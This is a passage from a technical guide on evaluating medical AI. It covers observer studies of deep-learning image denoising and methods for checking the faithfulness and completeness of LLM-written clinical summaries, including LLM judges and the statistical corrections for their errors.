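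Denoising significantly improved SSIM and root-mean-square error in every test but did not significantly change the AUC in any. The abstract's claim that denoising "often degraded" detection is stronger than the significance tests support. In some example images, the network erased a real defect that was still visible in the noisy low-dose scan, and in others it created a false one.

To explain the result, Yu and colleagues split the observer's detectability into independent parts,

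d′² = Σ α²/λ,

where α is the defect's average strength in one part and λ is the variance of the noise there. The denoiser lowered both. With a single part, the earlier example gives 10²/10² = 1 before denoising and 3²/4² = 0.56 after it, and the square root of 0.56 is 0.75. A developer can use this split to see whether a network needs to preserve more contrast or remove more noise. Anyone who copies the paper's formula for the AUC should divide the detectability by 2 inside the error function. As printed, the formula gives 0.92 instead of 0.76 for a d′ of 1.

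Both studies used small networks that are now dated, and 200 training pairs is very few. Yu and colleagues say they are not suggesting that deep learning is broadly ineffective. Their observer also knew which defect to look for and where, while a radiologist has to search for it. Later studies have tested commercial products with radiologists.

### Running a study with radiologists

In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several readers interpret the same cases with each processing method. The tester

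1. collects cases with and without the signal, and a reference for each,
2. processes every case with every method,
3. shows all the images to all the readers in random order, without naming the method, and leaves enough time between versions of a case for readers to forget it,
4. asks readers to mark each suspected lesion and score their confidence,
5. calculates an AUC for each reader and method, and
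6. averages the differences between methods, with a confidence interval that allows for variation among both readers and cases.

Each reader uses every method, so an unusually skilled reader doesn't give one method an advantage. Hiding the method's name only partly blinds readers, because a denoised image looks smoother and experienced readers may recognise it.

The neck phantom study by Bellmann and colleagues is a good model for most of these steps. Thirteen radiologists with 3 to 14 years of experience practised on 20 images. For each method and dose, they then read 32 images with a lesion and 20 without. They did not know where lesions could appear, so they had to search every image.

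Step 4 requires a location because a reader can otherwise get credit for reporting a lesion in the wrong place. Bellmann and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that accepted an answer only if the reader's outline overlapped the true lesion well enough. With the learned reconstruction, the average area under the curve was 0.724 in the ordinary analysis and 0.407 in the stricter one. The stricter score can fall below 0.5, so the two scores are not on the same scale, but the gap suggests that readers often marked the wrong spot.

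The confidence interval in step 6 depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. Bellmann and colleagues treated their readers as a sample of all radiologists but their cases as fixed, so their result extends to other radiologists reading these phantoms, but not to other necks. A hospital will have new readers and new patients, so it needs an analysis that treats both as samples. Lesions in the same patient tend to resemble each other, so the analysis should sample whole patients rather than individual lesions.

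### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

A network that allows a lower dose may be worth using even if it shows lesions slightly less well. The non-inferiority margin is the largest such loss the tester will accept. It should be based on the harms in the specification, and clinicians have to agree on it before they see any results.

The margin is easier to judge when expressed as missed lesions. If the standard scan finds 83 of 100 lesions, a margin of 5 percentage points allows a new method that finds 78, which would raise the number missed from 17 to 22, or by almost a third. A margin for the AUC is harder to judge because its effect on missed lesions is less obvious. With false alarms held at 16%, a drop in an observer's AUC from 0.76 to 0.71 would reduce the share of lesions found from 50% to about 41%.

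The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above the negative margin. The result can differ from that of the usual test for a significant difference.

| Interval for new minus old, in points | Significant difference? | Non-inferior with a margin of 5? |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to +2 | No | Yes |
| −9 to +7 | No | Not established |
| −4.5 to −1.5 | Yes, worse | Yes |

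People often misread the result in the second row, because a small study can easily find no significant difference between two methods even when one misses far more lesions. The method in the last row is certainly worse, but within the agreed limit. If a hospital accepts several such methods one after another, comparing each only with the one before, the losses add up, so testers should keep comparing new methods with the original standard.

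Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, planned their CT study with a margin of 5 points. They expected to find 95% of lesions at the standard dose, and calculated that they needed 235 lesions for an 80% chance of passing if the methods were equally good. The number matches the standard formula for two separate groups,

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 2p(1 − p) / margin²,

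where p is the expected detection rate. Readers found only 83%, and for that rate the formula gives 698 lesions. The study had 348. Two reconstructions of the same scan agree on most lesions, which reduces the number needed. If they disagreed on 10% of lesions, about 250 would do, or somewhat more because of the similarity between lesions in one patient. The tests that Njølstad and colleagues report are for differences in either direction, so their finding of no significant difference between reconstructions does not establish non-inferiority.

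### Lower doses in liver CT

The study's 44 patients had known liver metastases. Each had a standard scan, then two more during the same injection of contrast agent, at about 54% and 36% of the standard dose. A commercial deep learning reconstruction and an older iterative method produced images from every scan. Two radiologists with over 20 years of experience searched the images without knowing the dose or method. A third radiologist set the reference using the standard scans and all the patients' earlier and later imaging.

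The table gives the share of lesions that at least one reader found. Njølstad and colleagues' published counts can also be used to calculate this share separately for lesions of up to 5 mm.

| Dose | Reconstruction | All 348 lesions | Over 10 mm (115) | Over 5 to 10 mm (169) | Up to 5 mm (64) | False lesions marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Iterative | 83.0% | 90% | 84% | 67% | 25 |
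| Standard | Deep learning | 83.0% | 91% | 84% | 66% | 21 |
| Medium | Iterative | 63.8% | 80% | 58% | 50% | 15 |
| Medium | Deep learning | 65.2% | 86% | 59% | 45% | 18 |
| Low | Iterative | 57.8% | 86% | 48% | 33% | 24 |
| Low | Deep learning | 58.9% | 87% | 53% | 25% | 20 |

Deep learning images had 40% less noise than iterative ones on average and a 67% better contrast-to-noise ratio, but at equal dose, readers found about the same number of lesions with either method. With deep learning at the medium dose, their detection rate was 17.8 points lower than on the standard iterative images, well over the 5-point margin. Most of the missed lesions were 10 mm or smaller. A specification that requires 5 mm lesions to remain detectable would rule out this dose reduction, even though readers still detected larger lesions fairly well.

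Readers found slightly fewer of the smallest lesions with deep learning at every dose, 16 against 21 at the lowest. The numbers are too small to prove a difference, but the decrease is consistent with the simulations in which detection worsened most for small signals.

Counting a lesion as found if either reader marked it gives a higher detection rate than one radiologist would achieve. Individual readers found 71% to 73% of lesions at the standard dose, 56% to 58% at the medium dose and 50% to 51% at the low dose. These individual figures are the relevant ones for a hospital where one radiologist reads each scan.

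Some of the drop from 83.0% may be due to timing instead of dose. The standard scan always came first, and by the time of the others the liver's brightness had fallen by about 6 HU from 128 HU as the contrast agent washed out. Dark metastases stand out less in a darker liver. Timing doesn't explain the further drop from the medium to the low dose, because the researchers varied the order of those two scans and the liver's brightness differed by less than 1 HU between them. It also can't affect the comparison between reconstructions, since both used the same scans.

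### Studies that found gains

*Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (Kanan, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compared the same two products in 121 patients, at one dose. Two readers counted up to ten metastases per patient, with a month between versions of the same scan. The senior reader counted 733 with the strongest deep learning setting and 686 with the iterative method, a significant difference. The junior reader's counts, 686 and 673, did not differ significantly.

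A higher count can include false lesions, and the study could not measure false alarms in healthy livers because every patient had at least one metastasis. Kanan and colleagues checked the counts only where both readers had found more lesions with the same method. In ten patients, the check confirmed 14 metastases that the readers had missed on the iterative images, with a median size of 7 mm. In one patient, it confirmed an 11 mm metastasis that they had missed on the deep learning images. This is good evidence that denoising sometimes reveals a real lesion, but most of the senior reader's 47 extra marks remain unchecked.

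The study also shows why two readers are too few. Their gains were 13 and 47 lesions, an average of 30. If the readers were a random sample of radiologists, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain would run from −186 to +246 lesions.

Kanan and colleagues used thinner slices and a lower dose than Njølstad and colleagues used for their standard scan, so denoising may have helped more. But noise alone doesn't explain the different results, because Njølstad and colleagues also had low-dose images that were almost as noisy. Before deep learning was applied, the noise in muscle was 16.0 HU in Kanan and colleagues' images and 15.1 HU in the low-dose images of Njølstad and colleagues. Their readers each found only two more lesions with deep learning at that dose.

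In the neck phantoms, deep learning had an AUC of 0.724, significantly higher than iterative reconstruction (0.696) and filtered back projection (0.671). Bellmann and colleagues had found no significant loss with deep learning at a tenth of the dose. Lesion size may explain why this differs from the liver results, since all their lesions were 1 cm wide and the liver study also found no significant loss at lower doses for lesions larger than 1 cm.

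The studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. At equal dose, deep learning reconstruction probably helps readers a little, though the gain varies between readers. None of the studies supports halving the dose when lesions under 1 cm matter.

*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) also reports better detection, in a study of 47 patients with three readers. The study compared a newer learned reconstruction with an older one, so it doesn't show how either compares with conventional processing.

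### Good ratings and new artefacts

Many studies ask radiologists to rate images instead of finding lesions in them. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* had four neuroradiologists rate 113 pairs of conventional and accelerated images on a five-point scale. The accelerated images were produced with Deep Resolve, a Siemens Healthineers product. The paper concludes that image quality was preserved, but ratings like these can stay high even when the images gain false details.

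In the Deep Resolve Boost study that Iagaru and colleagues quote, published in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, Hakim, Rohner and colleagues found new artefacts in 84.8% of sequences, the separate series of images within an examination. That figure does not count patients or false lesions. Image quality was as good as or better than in the standard version in 95.7% of sequences. If both percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 80.5% had a new artefact and were still rated no worse overall.

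The new artefacts were most common in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. The accelerated images also showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly, and existing artefacts became more pronounced in 27.3% of sequences. Iagaru and colleagues quote the figures but give neither the criteria for calling an artefact new nor a rate for artefacts that resemble disease. To measure that rate, readers would have to mark suspected lesions on both versions and check each one against the rest of the examination, as the researchers did for two patients.

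Measuring observers' confidence can't replace a detection test either. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* (2026), two neuroradiologists saw sharper edges in deep learning reconstructions of MRI scans of 25 patients' eye sockets, but were no more confident about detecting lesions. Even if their confidence had risen, they might still have been wrong more often.

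### Signals the task does not name

A detection task covers only signals that someone chose in advance, so a network could pass a test for 1 cm liver lesions and still erase a small blood clot or add a false vessel elsewhere.

Testers can reduce this problem by varying the signal. *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach* (Yu, Rahman and Jha, 2022) tested one denoiser on round signals of five sizes, from 10 to 30 mm, at four levels of contrast. The test used 200 images with the signal and 200 without for each of the 20 combinations. Overall, SSIM rose from 0.40 to 0.77 after denoising, while the AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.665. Detection did not improve for any of the 20 signals. At the highest contrast, detection fell less for larger signals, which suggests that the network blurred fine detail.

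A pattern like this supports predictions about signals between those tested. If a network loses discs of 10 and 15 mm, it will very likely lose one of 12 mm. The pattern is weaker evidence about a thin vessel or a change in texture, so those need their own tests if the specification includes them.

A list of signals is much less effective for catching false additions, because a network can add something unlisted anywhere in the image. Readers can help by marking everything that looks abnormal, including on scans of healthy people, and sFRC can check the areas where readers don't expect disease.

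Finding a lesion may not be enough to decide what to do about it. At the standard dose, the readers in the study by Njølstad and colleagues found the same number of lesions with iterative and deep learning reconstruction. But at least one of them correctly judged 17 of the 51 benign lesions to be benign on the iterative images, compared with 9 on the deep learning images. These are small numbers from one study, but if the decision is whether to order a biopsy, the tester should also measure how well readers can tell benign lesions from cancer.

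## Checking a summary against its sources

A tester has to search a summary for unsupported statements and for omissions separately. The search for unsupported statements starts from the summary and looks for evidence in the record, while the search for omissions starts from the record and looks for the important facts in the summary. Each search gives its own score:

support rate = supported claims in the summary / all claims in the summary

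coverage = key facts found in the summary / all key facts in the record

A key fact is one that experts have marked in advance as something the summary must contain.

If a summary of Mrs K's hospital stay said only that she had pneumonia, its support rate would be 100%, even though it left out facts such as the stopped warfarin. Better software can't change this, because the support rate covers only the claims a summary makes. A developer who tunes a system only for its support rate may well end up with short, vague summaries that score perfectly.

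### Searching for unsupported statements

To find unsupported statements, the tester

1. splits the summary into single claims,
2. finds the passages in the record that bear on each claim,
3. decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it, and
4. grades the harm that each unsupported claim could do.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automated the first three steps. A language model splits both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each claim in the summary, the software retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant statements from the notes, and a language model compares them with the claim. One machine-written summary linked a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. He had septic shock and was intubated, but the link between the two was false. The nursing notes showed that staff had intubated him for a procedure, so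 the software labelled the claim "not supported".

Splitting sentences into single claims makes such errors easier to isolate, because a sentence may be partly right. It also turns clinical shorthand into claims a checker can assess. In doctors' own summaries, 19.8% of sentences were fragments, instructions or questions that are neither true nor false, compared with 0.4% of the single claims a model extracted from the same texts. But splitting can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and then several diseases that the tests had not found. The splitter turned this into a claim that an ultrasound scan of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot show.

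The choice of splitter also affects the error rate. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, cite an earlier finding that the number of facts extracted per sentence varies by up to 2.6 times between language models. A summary with two errors would have an error rate of 10% if it were split into 20 claims, but about 4% if it were split into 52. A tester should use the same splitter for every system and report errors per summary as well as per claim.

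In the second step, missing a passage makes a good claim look unsupported. In Chung and colleagues' results, the number of retrieved statements had a larger effect than any other setting, and performance was still improving at 50 statements, the most their hardware could handle.

For the third step, *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule that the checking model must copy an exact quotation from the record for every claim it accepts. A person can then check an accepted claim in seconds, but a rejected one takes longer because there is nothing to quote and someone has to search the record.

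For the fourth step, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) classifies an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise.

### Searching for omissions

To find omissions, experts read the source documents and list the key facts before they see any summary, because a fluent summary seems complete whatever it leaves out. The tester then marks each fact as present, missing or contradicted. Having at least two experts write lists independently also helps, since the facts that only one of them lists show how much the choice of key facts depends on the person.

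Grolleau and colleagues asked senior doctors for three key facts per patient, such as a new diagnosis, a change of treatment or a follow-up appointment. A busy clinician could routinely supply that many. But the doctors took the facts from a colleague's discharge summary, not from the notes, and they could choose from a language model's suggestions. The list would therefore probably omit anything the colleague forgot. If it included a fact that only the colleague knew, the AI system would be marked down for missing it, even though the system had seen only the notes.

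GPT-4o's summaries contained 48% of the key facts when it received all the notes at once, and 65% when it worked through them one by one and revised its draft. These figures are hard to interpret because some of the missing facts may not have been in the notes at all. A tester can avoid this problem by checking every key fact against the system's input and separately counting those that aren't there.

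A list of key facts also can't catch an omission that nobody thought of. Asgari and colleagues had reviewers go through the source sentence by sentence and mark everything relevant that was missing from the note. This is more thorough, but the reviewers had the finished note available, which could have influenced what they judged relevant. A practical compromise is to check every case against key facts and review a small sample sentence by sentence to estimate how much the lists miss.

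### What doctors found in 450 notes

Asgari and colleagues tested notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of general practice consultations. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultations, varying the instructions and processing steps. Two doctors from a group of 50 reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Asgari and colleagues called a sentence a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it.

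| | Unsupported sentences | Omitted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Published rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as unsupported sentences, although the published omission rate is only a little more than twice the other. The omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which contain nearly four times as many sentences as the notes, while the unsupported rate is a share of the sentences in the notes. An unsupported sentence was more likely to be serious (44% were major, against 17% of omissions), but major omissions still outnumbered major unsupported sentences by more than three to one.

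Of the unsupported sentences, 43% were made up and 30% involved negation, such as recording that a patient doesn't have a symptom. Others gave the wrong context or cause. Major errors appeared most often in the plan for treatment and follow-up, the part the next doctor is most likely to act on.

An error rate per claim can sound reassuring until someone works out the rate per summary. With an error rate of 1% and 20 claims, the chance of at least one error is

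1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%,

if errors are independent. If the same number of errors always came in groups of four, only 5% of summaries would contain any, but those would be very bad. For the average note of 29 sentences in the study by Asgari and colleagues, the formula gives 35%. The real share was probably lower, because the errors were concentrated. A single experiment, in which the model first extracted facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from them, accounted for 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences. It also produced 47 major omissions, compared with 24 in an earlier experiment that skipped the extraction. So splitting a text into facts may be useful for checking it and harmful for writing it.

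The rate of 1.47% therefore averages good and bad configurations and doesn't describe any one system. Revised instructions cut major omissions from 24 to 10 in 25 notes, and major unsupported sentences from 4 to 1, though the drop from 4 to 1 is too small to mean much. Asgari and colleagues work for Tortus AI, a London company, and were testing their own note-writing system. They claim in their abstract that they brought major errors below the rates reported for human note-takers. But the human figures they cite, at least one error and four omissions per note, come from work that did not grade errors by harm, so the claim compares major machine errors with human errors of every kind.

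Comparing rates between studies is even less reliable. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only two of the studies tested a system on data from another institution or population, and only one analysed the risks to patients.

### Entailment models and LLM judges

The clinicians who checked claims for Chung and colleagues spent 1,618 hours on 100 patients. No developer can repeat that for every new version of a summariser, so most use a model for at least part of the checking.

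An entailment model is a fairly small network that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A premise entails a hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis. For example, "CT shows a 6 mm nodule, possibly a scar" entails "CT shows a nodule" and contradicts "CT shows nothing abnormal". It neither entails nor contradicts "The nodule is a scar". To check a summary, the tester uses the source as the premise and each sentence or claim in the summary as a hypothesis.

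Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, applied an entailment model to 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by three language models. A summary's faithfulness score was the share of its sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. Giving the language models related research abstracts raised the average entailment probability by 0.0125. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, the increase was highly statistically significant, but readers probably wouldn't notice it. One person also rated 51 summaries on a scale from 1 to 3. Unsupported claims got by far the worst average, 1.55, although the models were instructed to use only the trial record.

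Entailment models can perform poorly on medical text. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, describe one that classified health claims correctly only half the time. Their own checker uses fixed rules to compare numbers, dates and negations, and they report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 on 3,786 claims. Before relying on such figures, a tester should find out whether they refer to detecting supported or unsupported claims, because a checker can be very good at confirming supported claims but poor at finding unsupported ones.

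An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score another model's output. It can combine several passages, follow a detailed marking scheme and explain its verdict. It can also look for omissions if it is given the key facts. Without them, it has to decide what matters, and models are bad at this. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which five models judged answers to patients' questions. Their average accuracy was 0.976 on whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, but 0.682 on whether something was missing, with one model scoring only 0.13.

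AI judges can also favor AI-written summaries. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4 judge that rated summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when people preferred the human-written ones. But a later study of hospital records found that GPT-4o rated its own summaries more harshly than another model did.

A summary may score low on completeness for a trivial reason rather than because clinical information is missing. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, had a judge rate 103 summaries from their company's app. Some scored very low on completeness, mainly because they did not repeat the patient's name after the first sentence, as the researchers found when they read them. Human experts had also rated summaries from the app, but by different criteria, so the researchers couldn't use those ratings to check the judge. A tester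 who wants to replace people with a judge has to give both the same criteria.

### Validating a judge

To find out how far to trust a judge, the tester

1. draws a sample of claims or key facts from real summaries, including enough errors to measure how many the judge catches,
2. has several experts label each one without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's,
3. settles disagreements by a vote or discussion, and keeps a record of how often they occurred,
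4. compares the judge with the result, separately for each type of error, and
5. compares each expert with the others in the same way.

This sample can't include the cases used to write the judge's instructions. The tester has to repeat the validation when the judge changes, and should preferably repeat it when the summariser changes, because a new summariser may make different mistakes.

Raw agreement is a poor measure if errors are rare. When 90% of claims are supported, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time and never finds an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

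κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1, or 100%.

Grolleau and colleagues used kappa to validate a "jury" of ten language models that voted on whether a summary contained each key fact. They tested the jury on summaries from two systems, using 90 key facts from 30 patients at one hospital, and compared its votes with the majority vote of seven doctors. For comparison, they measured each doctor against the majority of the other six.

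| | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jury, summaries by GPT-4o | 81% | 66% to 92% |
| Jury, summaries by DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 59% to 88% |
| Average single doctor, summaries by GPT-4o | 67% | 49% to 83% |

If about 65% of the facts are present, a kappa of 81% means agreement on roughly 82 of the 90 facts, and a kappa of 67% means agreement on about 76 or 77. So the jury's lead over a single doctor is about six facts.

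The researchers conclude that the jury is non-inferior to a single doctor, with a margin of 10 points. For GPT-4o, the difference in kappa was 15 points, with an interval from −1 to 29, which lies entirely above −10. For DeepSeek-R1, the interval ran from −11 to 15. Because this extends below −10, non-inferiority is not established there by the usual rule, and the reported P value of less than 0.001 is hard to reconcile with the interval. The result is still encouraging for the narrow task of finding a given fact in a short summary. Deciding which facts belong in the summary is much harder, and in this study people did that.

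Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested AI judges on the broader questions in PDSQI-9, a questionnaire clinicians use to rate a summary. It covers nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and brevity, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 40 test summaries that seven people had also scored. The intraclass correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.818. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the summaries rather than disagreement between the raters. Each evaluation took the judge 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while people needed about 10 minutes.

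Another measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.677 for the same judge, and the intraclass correlation fell to 0.710 on a second task with 31 summaries. The median difference between human and machine scores was 0, but a statistical test still found that the scores differed systematically. The main reason for caution is that the coefficient covers all nine qualities together. A judge could agree closely with people on organisation and brevity and still miss an invented drug dose, so a tester who cares about doses needs a separate figure for them.

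Adding models helped in one study and hurt in the other. Grolleau and colleagues' jury did better than any of its members, whereas Croxford and colleagues' best panel reached a correlation of only 0.768, below the single judge. This is probably because the jurors voted separately, while the panel discussed each summary before scoring it. Separate votes are useful only if the voters make different mistakes, and discussion can remove those differences. In one case, o3-mini alone gave a summary 3 points for organisation, the same as the human score, because one event was out of place. When three copies of o3-mini discussed the same question, they agreed on 5.

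The comparison with human experts also has to be fair. For machine-written summaries, VeriFact's verdicts agreed with the clinicians' final labels on 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. From this, Chung and colleagues suggest that the software outperforms the average clinician. But agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with another fallible individual. If two equally accurate clinicians choose between two labels and make independent errors, they agree 88.5% of the time when each is right about 94% of the time, which would be better than the software's 88.8%. For sentences, the same calculation gives about 92%, close to the software's 92.7%. Clinicians often make mistakes on the same difficult claims, so their real accuracy may be lower than this, but the published figures don't show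 that the software is better.

The clinicians also agreed less about errors than the overall figures suggest. Among individual claims in machine-written summaries that at least one of three clinicians labelled "not supported", agreement was only 34%. If the study counted agreement over pairs, a two-to-one split scores 33%, so the three were rarely unanimous that such a claim was wrong. Choosing only claims with at least one negative vote automatically lowers the figure, but a judge trained or tested on one expert's labels would still largely be learning that person's habits.

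### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Once the tester knows how often a judge is wrong, she can correct the error rate it reports. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it accepts. If p is the true share of unsupported claims,

share flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

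p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 96% flags 8% of claims. The true rate is then 0.04/0.66, or about 6%. For 10,000 claims, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 424 | 182 | 606 |
| Supported claims | 376 | 9,018 | 9,394 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

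The judge accepts 96% of supported claims, but these so outnumber the unsupported ones that only 53% of its flags are correct. A clinician who reviewed every flag would spend nearly half the time on supported claims and would still miss 182 unsupported ones.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the tester estimated 96% from 100 supported claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 98%. With a specificity of 98%, the true error rate would be about 9%. With a specificity of 90%, false alarms alone could account for more than the 8% of claims flagged, so the true rate could be zero. She needs many more than 100 claims to estimate a rate this low precisely.

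Reviewing equal numbers of flagged and accepted claims saves work but requires weighting the results by each group's share of all claims. In this example, only about four of 200 accepted claims would be unsupported, so the estimate of what the judge misses would depend on those four. Deliberately adding errors to summaries can provide more cases for testing the judge, though these errors may be easier to detect than natural ones.

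A published result shows how much such a correction can matter. Dua and colleagues used a language model to check whether facts in doctors' discharge summaries had support in the earlier notes, and found support for 18.8%. They then had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, recheck 797 verdicts without seeing them. It agreed with 89.9% of the "supported" verdicts and 86.0% of the "not supported" ones. If the second model was right, and the same rates hold for the doctors' facts, the true share with support is

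0.188 × 0.899 + 0.812 × 0.140 = 28%.

The second model also makes mistakes, so 28% isn't necessarily closer to the truth. A small clinician check does little to show which figure is more accurate. Five clinicians judged four facts each and agreed with 19 of 20 verdicts, but the confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from 76% to 99%. Each clinician saw a different patient, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed with one another.

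### When an unsupported statement is reasonable

By either figure, 19% or 28%, most of what these doctors wrote had no identifiable source in the notes. Dua and colleagues studied 200 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, an older part of the MIMIC collection, and built a framework called FairSumEval to deal with this. FairSumEval splits the doctor's summary and a machine-written one into single facts, then checks whether the notes support each fact and whether the other summary also contains it.

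The doctors' summaries contained 33,522 facts, of which 6,301 had support. Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, included 2,091 (33%) of the supported facts in its own summaries. Its coverage of all the facts the doctors wrote would be only 8%, mostly because the unsupported facts were not in its input. Med42, a medical model, covered 43% of the supported facts.

To measure overlap in both directions, FairSumEval uses

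overlap = m / (r + g − m),

where r and g are the numbers of facts in the doctor's summary and the generated one, and m is the average number that match. Llama had an average overlap of 0.255 for supported facts and 0.030 for unsupported ones. The two scores were only weakly related from one patient to the next, so neither can stand in for the other.

This also exposes a problem with older scores such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a doctor's summary. For Llama, ROUGE correlated at 0.49 with the overlap in unsupported facts and only 0.10 with the overlap in supported ones. ROUGE may therefore be a poor measure of how well a system used the record. An entailment-based score that compared the generated summary with the notes was only weakly related to either overlap, which makes sense because it doesn't measure whether the summary chose the facts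 that mattered.

The low share of supported facts comes partly from the data. Chung and colleagues explain that MIMIC-III has notes from intensive care but not from other wards or outpatient clinics. Dua and colleagues also left out laboratory results and medication orders. In 86 of the 200 cases, the notes were too long for the models, so the researchers kept only the earliest ones. Dropping the later notes isn't the main cause, since the share was even lower, 14.3%, in the 114 cases with complete notes. A hospital with a full electronic record would probably find support for more of its doctors' statements.

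By this strict standard, 81% of the doctors' facts were unsupported, compared with 35% of Llama's. Doctors know things that nobody wrote down, so the higher figure doesn't mean their summaries were worse. A model that has only the record must have either inferred an unsupported statement or made it up.

A summary can include a sensible inference that isn't in its sources. Suppose a patient's kidney function fell two days after she started a diuretic, and the summary lists the diuretic as the cause. Many doctors would suspect the same, but nobody wrote it down, and the real cause might be a blockage. If the summary presents the link as established, the next doctor may stop the drug and not look for other causes.

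The tester should record two judgments about such a statement: whether the record supports it, and whether a clinician finds it reasonable. If the record doesn't support it, it counts as an unsupported claim even if the clinician finds it reasonable, though the reasonable ones should also be counted separately. A checker that accepted anything plausible would miss the errors that readers are least likely to notice. The specification should define whether the system may make inferences. If it may, the summary should mark them as such, for example with "possibly due to the diuretic". In one of their experiments, Asgari and colleagues told the model not to link conditions to causes unless the doctor had done so.

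### Errors that single claims can hide

A summary can mislead even when every claim in it is true and supported, for example by leaving out uncertainty. Suppose a radiologist reports that a scan suggests a blood clot, and adds in the next sentence that the image is blurred and needs repeating before anyone starts treatment. A summary with only the first sentence passes a check for unsupported claims. It fails a check for omissions only if someone listed the doubt as part of the key fact. Splitting text into separate facts makes this worse when it separates a finding from its qualification, so experts should write "possible clot, repeat scan before treatment" as one key fact.

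A summary can also change the order of events. "The patient had a bowel bleed" and "The patient took warfarin" may both be correct, but which came first matters a great deal. Checkers may be weak at catching this. VeriFact's results were no better when the judge received the retrieved statements with dates and in chronological order than when it received them in order of relevance, and Chung and colleagues suspect that the judge made little use of timing. A tester can write the sequence as a claim, such as "The bleeding began while she was taking warfarin", and check it against the dates in the record.

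In a real case that Grolleau and colleagues found, a patient had switched from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban, but the summary presented apixaban as a new treatment. A claim that the patient started apixaban would have passed, but the jury caught the error because the key fact described the switch. The switch matters to the next doctor, who needs to know whether the first drug had failed.

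A summary can also state a conclusion more broadly than its source does. If a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in 60 adults under 50, the summary "The drug lowers blood pressure" extends that result to everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared machine-written and human-written summaries of scientific work. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the machine-written summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

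Peters and Chin-Yee describe an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", but that figure compares odds, not probabilities. If 20% of human summaries contained a broad generalisation, about 55% of machine summaries would. That is 2.7 times as many, which is still a large difference. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Asking for accuracy doesn't seem to help. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* describes the study's 4,900 summaries and reports that models were twice as likely to overgeneralise when asked for accuracy as when asked for a simple summary. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* points out that the study tried only a few kinds of instruction and used mostly medical research. The human summaries also came from experts, who may be more careful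 than other writers. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest lowering the temperature setting, which makes a model's output less random. Williams set it to zero for all three models in the clinical trial study, but unsupported claims were still the most serious fault.

The tester can catch a broadened conclusion by listing the limits of each important finding before reading the summary: who took part, what they received, how long the effect lasted and how certain the researchers were. For example, a list showing that a trial included 60 adults, all under 50, makes it much harder for a lenient checker to accept "The drug lowers blood pressure" just because the trial found lower blood pressure.

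## Testing with unfamiliar, altered and hostile inputs

A test set usually resembles the data a system was built for, so a good score on it gives little idea of what happens when a hospital buys a different scanner or a drug chart fails to load. A tester has to create such conditions and score each one separately.

### A test matrix

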